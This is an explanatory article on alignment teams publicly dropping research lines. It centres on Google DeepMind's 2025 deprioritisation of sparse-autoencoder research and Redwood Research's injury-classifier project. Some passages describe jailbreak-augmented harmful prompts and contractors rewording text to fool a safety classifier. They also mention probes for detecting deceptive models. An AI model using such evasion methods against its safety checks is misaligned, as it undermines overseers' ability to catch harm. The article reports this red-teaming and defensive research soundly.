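# Public deprioritization announcements in alignment research

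## What a deprioritization announcement is

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published informal research notes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool on which the team had spent a great deal of effort. They reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. Partly for that reason, they wrote, the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment".

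A deprioritization announcement is a public statement by a research team that it will put less effort into a line of work, with its reasons. The cases here come from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A team that makes such an announcement may still continue some of the work. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs in their toolkit, and nine months later Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 language models. As far as the company knew, no AI laboratory had made a larger open release of interpretability tools. The release did not contradict their March statement, because supplying a tool to other people is different from doing fundamental research on how to improve it.

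### The tools in the DeepMind case

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not design, and mostly do not understand, the procedures the network ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) judges understanding by whether researchers can use what they know of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break a network into parts and study what each part does, or use a linear probe to look inside the network for a concept they have already chosen.

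Both tools work on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A single number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers, provided only a few concepts are active at once.

An SAE is a small network trained to undo this packing. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, and training pushes nearly all the entries of z to zero. A decoder then has to rebuild x from the few entries that remain. Each entry of z is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Most of the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. Researchers don't choose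 the concepts in advance. They work out afterwards what a latent responds to, usually from the texts that activate it most.

To train a linear probe, a researcher labels prompts as harmful or harmless and fits a weight for each entry of the model's activation vector x, so that the score w·x + b is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Any new prompt that scores above a chosen threshold counts as harmful. The probe takes little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work on more elaborate probes that informed Google DeepMind's use of probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a weakness of the simple method.

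An example from the DeepMind project shows how SAEs and linear probes differ. The team looked for the SAE latents that best separated a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones. One of the best latents responded to question marks. It separated the sets because only the harmless one contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The researchers could see what the latent responded to, so they noticed the flaw in their data and corrected it. A linear probe trained on the same labelled prompts would presumably have used the same cue, but its weights would not have revealed this. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest.

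SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Much earlier work graded SAEs on how accurately they rebuilt the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this measure is convenient to improve but need not track how well anyone understands the model. Researchers can instead test an SAE on a downstream task, which is a practical task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as recognising harmful requests. The test also needs a baseline, a simpler method for comparison, because a tool that works no better than an easier alternative may not be worth the effort of building. The DeepMind project used a linear probe as its baseline. A negative result is a finding that a method failed at what it was tested for or did no better than a simpler one.

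### Five claims in one statement

The DeepMind statement contains a negative result, but also four other claims, and different evidence would count against each of them.

| Claim | DeepMind's version | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Probes built on SAE latents did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent | A careful repeat of the experiment with a different outcome |
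| Inference about the method | SAEs in their current form are unlikely to transform interpretability | A better explanation of the result, or clear successes on other tasks |
| The team's decision | The team would turn to other research directions for now | Reason to think this team would have achieved more by carrying on |
| Advice to the field | Interpretability researchers had probably over-invested in SAEs | Reason to think other researchers would do more good on SAEs than elsewhere |
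| Reopening conditions | The team could imagine returning for an important and tractable direction, or after significant progress on SAEs' core issues | The team's refusal to reconsider once such a change had come about |

An announcement need not contain all five, and where it does, they do not stand or fall together. (A decision is not true or false as a measurement is. The question for a decision is whether it was sound, given the team's aims and its alternatives.)

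A result can be correct even if the inference drawn from it is doubtful. Smith and colleagues themselves offered competing explanations for their result. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working properly and the probe was combining many concepts into one score. Or the model may have the concept, and the SAE failed to learn it. The first explanation would not count against SAEs as an account of the model's own concepts, though they would still be a poor tool for this job.

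*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) goes further. It accepts that linear probes have beaten SAEs on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data, but rejects the conclusion that researchers should give up on sparse methods. It proposes sparse coding, which searches for a few active components afresh in each input instead of using an encoder learned in advance, as an SAE does. In a toy example, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, and the test data paired 1 with 3. SAEs failed on this unseen pair even with full supervision, while sparse coding recovered every concept. This result cannot settle what happens in a large language model, but it does show that a person can accept DeepMind's result and still dispute what follows from it.

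The inference could also survive the discovery of a serious bug in the harmful-intent experiment. Smith and colleagues described their own findings as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and they also relied on negative results from other groups, who had tried SAEs for other kinds of probing, for removing knowledge from a model and for steering its behaviour. The bug would not affect those results, so much of the case for the decision would remain.

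A team can also drop a project without concluding that the method is unsound. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an example. MIRI is a nonprofit that in 2017 began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with current machine learning. Three years later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They dropped it partly because it was moving slowly. MIRI's leaders thought the field was working against a deadline, the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities, and that work too slow to meet it was worth abandoning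 for something with a better chance, so the decision could be sound even if the theory was correct. Some staff kept trying to rescue the research. Outsiders could check little of it because MIRI kept most of the work private.

A team that advises the field to change direction needs reasons beyond those that justify its own change. In December 2025, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on researchers who shared the team's goals to join its turn towards more immediately useful work. The team said it chose its own problems by comparative advantage, or what it could do better than others. A laboratory with its own frontier models and a doctoral student with one small open model have different comparative advantages, so the evidence may justify one in leaving SAEs but not the other. Conversely, the field might have had too many people working on SAEs even if this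 team, which had already built and released a large collection of them, should have kept working on them.

Later events can satisfy a reopening condition without casting doubt on the original result. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training change that improved the performance of SAE-based probes on out-of-distribution data across eight datasets and two fairly small models. Google DeepMind used a newer training technique in Gemma Scope 2 and reported that it resolved certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope collection. It is hard to say whether either amounts to "significant progress", because the March statement set no threshold. The team wrote that it could imagine coming back, but did not promise to. Its return would not change the fact that the SAEs it tested in 2025 performed worse than a linear probe.

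### How it differs from neighbouring practices

A deprioritization announcement most closely resembles an ordinary paper with a negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared in February 2025, a month before the DeepMind statement, and the two share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a practitioner. With plentiful, balanced data, their selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs had no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. The paper concludes that current SAEs have shortcomings and urges other researchers to use strong baselines, but leaves open whether SAEs help with other tasks. It does not announce any decision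 about what the researchers or their employers would work on next.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which issues guidance to journals, defines retraction as a way of alerting readers to articles so seriously flawed that their conclusions cannot be relied on (quoted in MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*). Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists clear evidence of unreliable findings among the criteria. In March 2025, the DeepMind team revised its estimate of how much further research of the same kind would be worth, but it withdrew no paper. A team can lower that estimate even when every measurement it has published remains correct.

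Many lines of research end without a statement. The 2023 *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of the field's active projects, complained that alignment researchers had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". Researchers who silently abandon a line of work have still made a decision, often based on what they inferred from a result, but outsiders see only that the papers have stopped. They cannot tell whether the method failed, the money ran out, the work became confidential or the same people carried on under a new name.

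An organisation or a journalist may also announce a team's closure without reporting any finding about the team's research. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By August 2026 Achiam had left the company, one of several departures from its safety and alignment staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Platformer's article described a reorganisation and did not name any method that the team had tried and found inadequate, or any result that another laboratory could check. OpenAI's managers may have had a view on whether the team's work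 was worth continuing, but its closure is not evidence against any approach to alignment.

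## What Google DeepMind announced in March 2025, and on what evidence

On 26 March 2025, Smith and colleagues published their decision and much of the evidence for it in informal notes titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team did not think the material would make a good paper, but hoped the notes would be useful to other researchers. They describe an experiment on recognising harmful requests, some smaller pieces of work on SAEs, and the team's reasons for changing its priorities. Those reasons rested only partly on the experiment, so judging the decision also requires looking at the other groups' studies.

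### Why the team chose a practical test

Since nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, the team could not check its latents against the right answers. Informal evidence showed that SAEs clearly found far more structure in a model's activations than chance would produce. But when someone typed an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, some of the latents that activated had no clear explanation, and weak activations were often hard to interpret. Another known problem was feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Smith and colleagues doubted that anyone could fix all of these flaws, and were unsure whether a model has a set of "true concepts" to find.

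An imperfect tool could still be worth having, because a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves strangely, or whether it is deceiving people, may need only a rough account of its computation. The team therefore asked whether SAEs could do anything useful today that existing methods could not easily do. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with the ambitious problems, they should already help with something. This premise is open to dispute, because a method may need years of development before it becomes useful. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, grant that many great scientific advances took years to produce results, and think it reasonable to keep working on some future form of SAE, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are already good.

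The team wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might suit SAEs. The result would have been encouraging even if an SAE only came close to the baseline's score, provided it did so in a genuinely different way. If SAEs failed, the task could still be used to test later ones. Other researchers had already turned an earlier experiment on removing knowledge into part of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests.

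The task it settled on was training probes that keep working on out-of-distribution data. A linear probe is dense, meaning that it puts a weight on every entry of the activation vector x. A sparse probe on SAE latents uses only k entries of the much longer vector z. Its score is

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ + b

where z₁ to zₖ are the chosen latents and the probe ignores all the others. The team predicted that a sparse probe would generalise better than a dense one.

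The argument for this prediction starts from three things a probe can learn from its training data: noise, which is specific to the individual examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout that kind of data but fail when the data change; and the true signal, which holds in both settings. Given enough data, any reasonable probe will ignore the noise, so the question was which kind of probe would be better at ignoring spurious correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have given each of these its own latent or a small cluster of latents. A probe restricted to a few latents would then pick those out and have little capacity left for spurious correlations, while a dense probe could exploit any number of them. The team did not expect SAEs to do better on data like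 the training data, because a linear probe learns from labels and an SAE does not.

### The harmful-intent experiment

The team used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters, and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would have complied. To make the task harder, it added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model past its safety training) to some harmful prompts and edited others so that they still looked harmful but asked for something innocent. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. The out-of-distribution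 (OOD) set had 3,850 examples, which came from different datasets and used jailbreaks held out of training.

A model processes a prompt as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and each token has its own activations. The team had to turn these activations into one score per prompt. Using each latent's highest value in the prompt generally worked best. Using the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, possibly because the model gathers information about the whole request there.

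The team's existing SAEs might have been at an unfair disadvantage on this task. The team had made them for the chat version of the model but trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat. After some disappointing results, the team trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on a smaller amount of it. Both approaches helped about equally. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some of the latents so they could learn something new. These checks make it less likely that unsuitable training data explains the result, although the team suspected that its setup was too noisy to reveal small differences between the variants.

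The team scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the OOD set. (The notes are somewhat inconsistent about the number, since in the detailed results five latents were enough to close most of the gap.) SAE probes therefore did worse than the linear probe on OOD data, where the team had expected them to have an advantage.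 Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, though the best single latent from the fine-tuned SAEs came close in some cases.

The baseline was almost perfect, so the experiment could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs, though it could still show that they failed. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, that a score slightly below the baseline would have been fine. Nanda took the size of the gap between the SAEs and the baseline as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

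A sparse probe might fail simply because it has too few latents to work with. A further test removed that limit by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, so the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. On the training data and new data of the same kind, it scored at most 0.0024 lower than a probe trained on the real activations. On the OOD set, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones, a gap that a team testing only on familiar data would have missed. Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

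SAEs did help find flaws in the data. The latent for question marks exposed one difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, and there were others in the formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. It acknowledged that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", because the linear probe would presumably have done worse on the OOD set without the cleaning. Some of the linear probe's score is therefore due to the SAEs, but the team did not report how much. It thought it could probably have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

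Because the flaws are in the dataset, the SAE used to find them need not belong to the model that the researcher wants to probe. A team could search its data with a smaller open model that already has SAEs, then train a probe on a larger model that has none.

In hindsight, the team was less sure that its prediction had been a fair test. It suggested that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, or that the SAE might lack latents for parts of the true signal. The SAE might also represent spurious cues as neatly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to rely on the real ones. The team was no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution, and Marks argued that it might well not. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the prediction as largely false, with a partial exception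 for classifiers that detect personal information.

### Evidence from other tasks

No single failure could be strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited them. Smith and colleagues were more concerned by the shortage of successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat a baseline.

#### Probing

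The broadest evidence came from Kantamneni and colleagues. Their 113 datasets included tasks such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page and whether one statement followed logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that a different group had trained.

In their main comparison, the researchers chose a method for each dataset before looking at the test data. They trained the five standard classifiers, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. The change in test AUROC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. The procedure guards against a mistake that had misled the researchers in early work. Kantamneni and Engels recount that they had compared each method's best score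 on the test data, and SAEs appeared to win on some very noisy datasets. When they had to choose a method in advance, they could not reliably tell which would win.

The researchers expected SAEs to help most where a dense probe would struggle, so they varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation data untrustworthy, so for the flipped labels they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe. SAEs showed no overall advantage at any point in these ranges.

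Eight of the datasets had out-of-distribution versions, and these are the closest parallel to DeepMind's experiment. The researchers created most of them by changing the language of the text or the names in it. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, and in one case the reason was clear. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A probe on this latent was sparse and easy to interpret, but it still depended on the text being in English.

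Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a more favourable result, finding that SAE probes were slightly better than linear ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's group did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they built a stronger baseline that could also draw on the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent success had come from comparing SAEs with a baseline that used less of the text.

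Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newer designs had improved on the field's usual measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations at a given sparsity, but those improvements do not seem to have carried over to the practical task of probing. Though less prominent, this finding may be the most relevant one for a team deciding whether to keep improving SAEs.

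The study has limits. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, presented it as one carefully evaluated data point. Their main comparison used the same layer of the model for every task. A reader objected that this could hurt SAE probes more than the baselines, since a dense probe can combine many weak cues when the concept is not clearly represented at that layer. Someone replied that this was true in principle but doubted that it would change much. Kantamneni and Engels still thought SAEs were the most convenient way to find flaws in a dataset, partly because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed. They had wanted SAEs to win, so a lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the negative result.

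#### Unlearning

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models without damaging their other knowledge. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, so to find the questions it actually knew the answers to, they put each question's four answers in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions it got right in every order. This left 172 questions for one of the models.

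They then looked for latents that were often active on text about dangerous biology and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number, because setting it to zero was not enough. One of these latents responded to text about evolution and natural selection. When it was set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. At about −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence.

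Farrell and colleagues compared SAEs with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a baseline method that fine-tunes the model's weights. SAEs could suppress about as much of the hazardous knowledge as RMU, but they did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. SAEs seemed to do better on another measure, because they reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary web text less than RMU did. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change in either how people train SAEs or how they intervene with them, which leaves open whether the problem was the SAEs or how the researchers used them.

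#### Steering

To steer a model is to push its output towards some concept, for example by changing its activations as it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of doing this on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. The model had to work the concept into its response to an ordinary instruction, and another language model gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

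3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A method cannot do well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the instruction. In a separate test, the researchers measured how well each method could detect the concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
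| SAE latent, matched by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than using an SAE, as did several forms of fine-tuning. Difference in means, which is about as simple as an intervention on activations can be, takes the model's average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that do not, and adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes. It beat SAEs on about 59% of concepts, with ties counting as half. However, the linear probe, the best baseline in DeepMind's experiment, steered worse than SAEs did, so the ranking of the methods depends a good deal on the task.

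The SAEs' detection scores also depended heavily on which latents were chosen. When Wu and colleagues matched latents to concepts by their published labels, SAEs scored 0.695. When they instead chose latents using the labelled examples that the other methods had learned from, the score rose to 0.917, close to that of a classifier that only counts words, but steering did not improve. The researchers thought the labels were at least partly responsible for the poor results, because the automatic system that wrote them tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used better-chosen and better-labelled latents to bring the performance of SAE steering close to that of a common form of fine-tuning, though not to that of prompting.

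#### How independent the evidence was

Two of the three studies had authors from the DeepMind team, and the third, AxBench, had none. The probing paper shares two authors with the March notes, and Arthur Conmy, also on the team, is an author of the unlearning paper. All three studies also used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which the team had trained and released, so a defect specific to that collection could have affected several results. That risk is somewhat smaller because Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with another group's SAEs on Llama, and Farrell and colleagues trained their own for one of their two models. Bias against SAEs is also an unlikely explanation for the poor results, since people who had spent years building them had good reason to hope for better.

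The team cited evidence both for and against SAEs. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had also found that linear probes worked better than SAE probes, in its case for detecting deceptive behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues had shown that SAEs could beat baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Smith and colleagues considered this a rather niche case, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE should capture easily. They saw more promise in early work on unlearning in image-generating models, on auditing models and on suggesting hypotheses about collections of text.

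### What the team decided and recommended

In the exchange with Marks, Nanda explained that several considerations together had led to the change of mind. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, researchers were finding more and more defects in them, and most of the successes seemed either contrived or confined to discovery. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result. Nanda also admitted that it was awkward to announce a general change of view alongside an experiment that was only one factor in it, even if that experiment had made the strongest impression.

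The decision was fairly narrow. The team would do less research on understanding and improving SAEs, "at least for the short term", and would explore other areas. It said that it was not committing to give up on SAEs, did not think them useless, and did not want everyone to stop working on them.

The team went further and forecast that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be". These techniques included transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate the computation done by one part of a model, and crosscoders, which can read several layers at once. Neither the harmful-intent experiment nor the three studies above had tested transcoders or crosscoders, so the forecast for them depended on their resemblance to SAEs. The team acknowledged that, in making any such prediction, it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from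 one that somebody will fix.

The team based its claim about the wider field on this forecast. It thought the large investment in SAEs had made most sense while people could hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. That now seemed less likely, so the team speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. It did not estimate how much effort was going into SAEs or how much would have been right. A reader who had valued SAEs as one tool among several, without ever hoping for a transformation, would have less reason to accept the conclusion.

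The team still recommended SAEs for exploration. It was particularly hopeful about using them to investigate unexplained model failures, where researchers do not yet know what to look for and so cannot label examples for a linear probe. It had also tried using them to find flaws in datasets.

The team still wanted researchers to study what limits SAEs, especially on practical tasks, and to find ways to measure and remove those limits. Researchers had instead put much of their effort into getting more accurate reconstructions from fewer active latents. A good project would take a known flaw, work out why it occurs, try a remedy and check whether the flaw has shrunk. The team cited the Matryoshka SAE as an example of recent progress, because a modest change to the training objective seemed to have substantially reduced feature absorption. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with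 much less compute, even if their quality fell somewhat, and for other methods that might give similar results. A slightly worse SAE that takes less compute to train could still be worthwhile for someone who wants a useful tool and no longer expects to find the model's true concepts.

The notes included some unfinished work of this kind. The usual sparsity penalty depends on how often latents are active on average, so training can satisfy it with a few latents that are active very often if the rest are active very rarely. The very active latents often seem to have no clear meaning. The team added a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency, which largely eliminated these latents and made reconstruction only slightly less accurate. It had not checked whether the resulting SAEs were better for probing or steering, and it warned that the change might just split each very active latent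 into several rarer ones that were equally hard to interpret. When a reader questioned the idea, a member of the team replied that they would probably have tested it further if they were continuing with SAEs, but had thought it better to release it than not. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team reported using a frequency penalty in its next collection of SAEs and repeated that it had deprioritised fundamental SAE research.

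The team would consider returning to SAEs if a new research direction were important and tractable enough, or if there were progress on the core problems. Outsiders could not easily tell when the first condition was met, because it depends on the team's own judgement. Progress on the core problems would be more visible, and other researchers could achieve it. The team still regarded the underlying aim, interpreting the concepts in a language model's activations, as crucial.

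For the time being, Google DeepMind planned to work on model diffing, which means finding what changed inside a model between two versions, such as before and after fine-tuning. It also planned to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, so that it could examine known cases of deception. Its other new subject was "thinking models", which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

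## What a failed project shows about a method

How much DeepMind's results count against SAEs depends on why the SAEs did badly. A project can fail because the team carried it out poorly, because the problem was very hard, because the idea behind the method was wrong, or because the test was unsuitable and even a sound method would probably have failed it. Only a wrong idea is a fault in the method. Outsiders often learn that a project failed but not why, so they have to judge how likely each explanation is.

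### How far a failure should lower confidence

How much a failed project counts against a method depends on why it failed. Suppose an observer gives a method a 0.3 chance of working, and the method then fails a good test, which a working method passes 80% of the time and a useless one passes 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such methods, 300 would work, and 60 of those would fail the test anyway. Of the 700 useless methods, 630 would fail. So 60 of the 690 failures would involve a working method, and the observer's estimate should fall to about 0.09.

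Now suppose the team executes poorly, so that even a working method passes only 40% of the time. Then 180 working methods fail along with the 630 useless ones, and the estimate falls only to about 0.22.

More generally, let p be the initial chance that the method works, s the pass rate of a working method and f the pass rate of a useless one. After a failure, the chance that the method works is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

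The same formula covers a very hard goal and an unsuitable test, again with invented pass rates and a starting estimate of 0.3.

| Circumstances | Working method passes | Useless method passes | Chance it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, good execution | 80% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Good test, weak execution | 40% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Very hard goal | 10% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Unsuitable test | 10% | 10% | 0.30 |

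When a project's goal is very hard, success shows that the method works, because a useless method would never succeed. Failure is almost no evidence against the method, because nearly every method would fail. An unsuitable test gives no information about the method, whether it passes or fails.

Observers seldom know for certain which of these situations applies. Someone who thinks good and weak execution are equally likely should end up at 0.16. This uncertainty makes a team's account of its own mistakes valuable, although a team that is fond of its method has a motive to blame the execution. The account is more convincing with evidence that something specific went wrong.

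### Poor execution: Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began its first empirical project in mid-2021. The team wanted to build an AI system that would reliably avoid one kind of bad behaviour, even when someone was trying hard to provoke it. They used descriptions of injuries in fiction as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a possible next sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

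In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this task to study adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that fool a model and researchers then train the model on them. In Redwood's strongest attack, contractors reworded a passage containing an injury until the classifier accepted it, while keeping the injury in. Their software highlighted the words that seemed to influence the classifier most and suggested replacements.

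Redwood Research first presented the results as progress. The team had set the classifier cautiously enough to reject more than half of all proposed continuations. At that setting, before any adversarial training, it let an injury through in about 0.003% of ordinary cases. Adversarial training lowered the estimate to 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error. It also raised the time a contractor needed to find a failure with the software from 13 minutes to 26.

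One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and commented that a mere doubling suggested the techniques had not made the classifier much more robust. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, had also hoped for more, but replied that the 4,900 examples from the software-assisted attacks were few for a model with 304 million parameters. Ziegler expected larger models to learn more from each example.

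Redwood later added a note to the post saying that its tone had been too positive and published a second, more critical assessment. The project had aimed for a classifier that never, as far as anyone could tell, let an injury through, and it had fallen well short. But Redwood denied having shown a negative result, because its own poor training choices could explain the outcome.

The team had some evidence for that explanation from a further check on software-assisted rewrites that it had kept out of training. With an ordinary cut-off instead of the cautious one, the classifier labelled more than 99% of them harmless, although 79% of the similar rewrites in the training set contained injuries. The classifier had evidently learned very little from the adversarial examples, so the project was a weak test of what adversarial training can do. Some of the remaining failures were also obvious. In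 about 40 minutes, a team member used the software to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

Redwood thought it knew several of the reasons the project had failed. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury in the text, so most of their examples were borderline and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks without getting better at recognising injuries.

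The injury project was poorly executed, and its task was also an unsuitable test. The classifier could fail simply because it did not understand that a sentence described someone being hurt. A bigger model would make fewer such mistakes, but this would teach researchers little about alignment, where the worry is that a capable system will understand what it is doing and do harm anyway. Redwood therefore wanted future tasks in which a model would need some skill to cause the "catastrophe" at all.

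Redwood concluded that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in a difficult setting while making many mistakes. This is a much weaker claim than saying that adversarial training doesn't work, and Redwood still considered the method one of the most promising ways to prevent rare but catastrophic failures. For its next experiments, it chose simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. When a reader asked why the team wasn't correcting its mistakes and continuing the injury project, Redwood replied that this would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that it would learn more quickly from simpler tasks.

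One critic thought the result needed no special explanation, calling it wholly unsurprising because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had failed for almost a decade to defend models against adversarial inputs. This argument depends on how likely the observer thought the method was to work beforehand. Someone who had given it only a 0.05 chance would lower that to about 0.03 after a failure with weak execution, and would have little hope for the method even if the execution was to blame. Another commenter replied that earlier work on text models was a better comparison than the failures with images, and others in the discussion agreed. A researcher who had worked on the project recalled fooling one of Meta's text classifiers by hand in about ten minutes, but needing Redwood's own software to fool Redwood's classifier. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the project achieved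 something.

In January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, looked back on the project with Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris said it had gone "surprisingly badly" and mainly criticised how Redwood had run it. He said the team should have published sooner and set a lower bar for success. He added that it should have expected to be bad at its first machine-learning paper and started with something that took a month.

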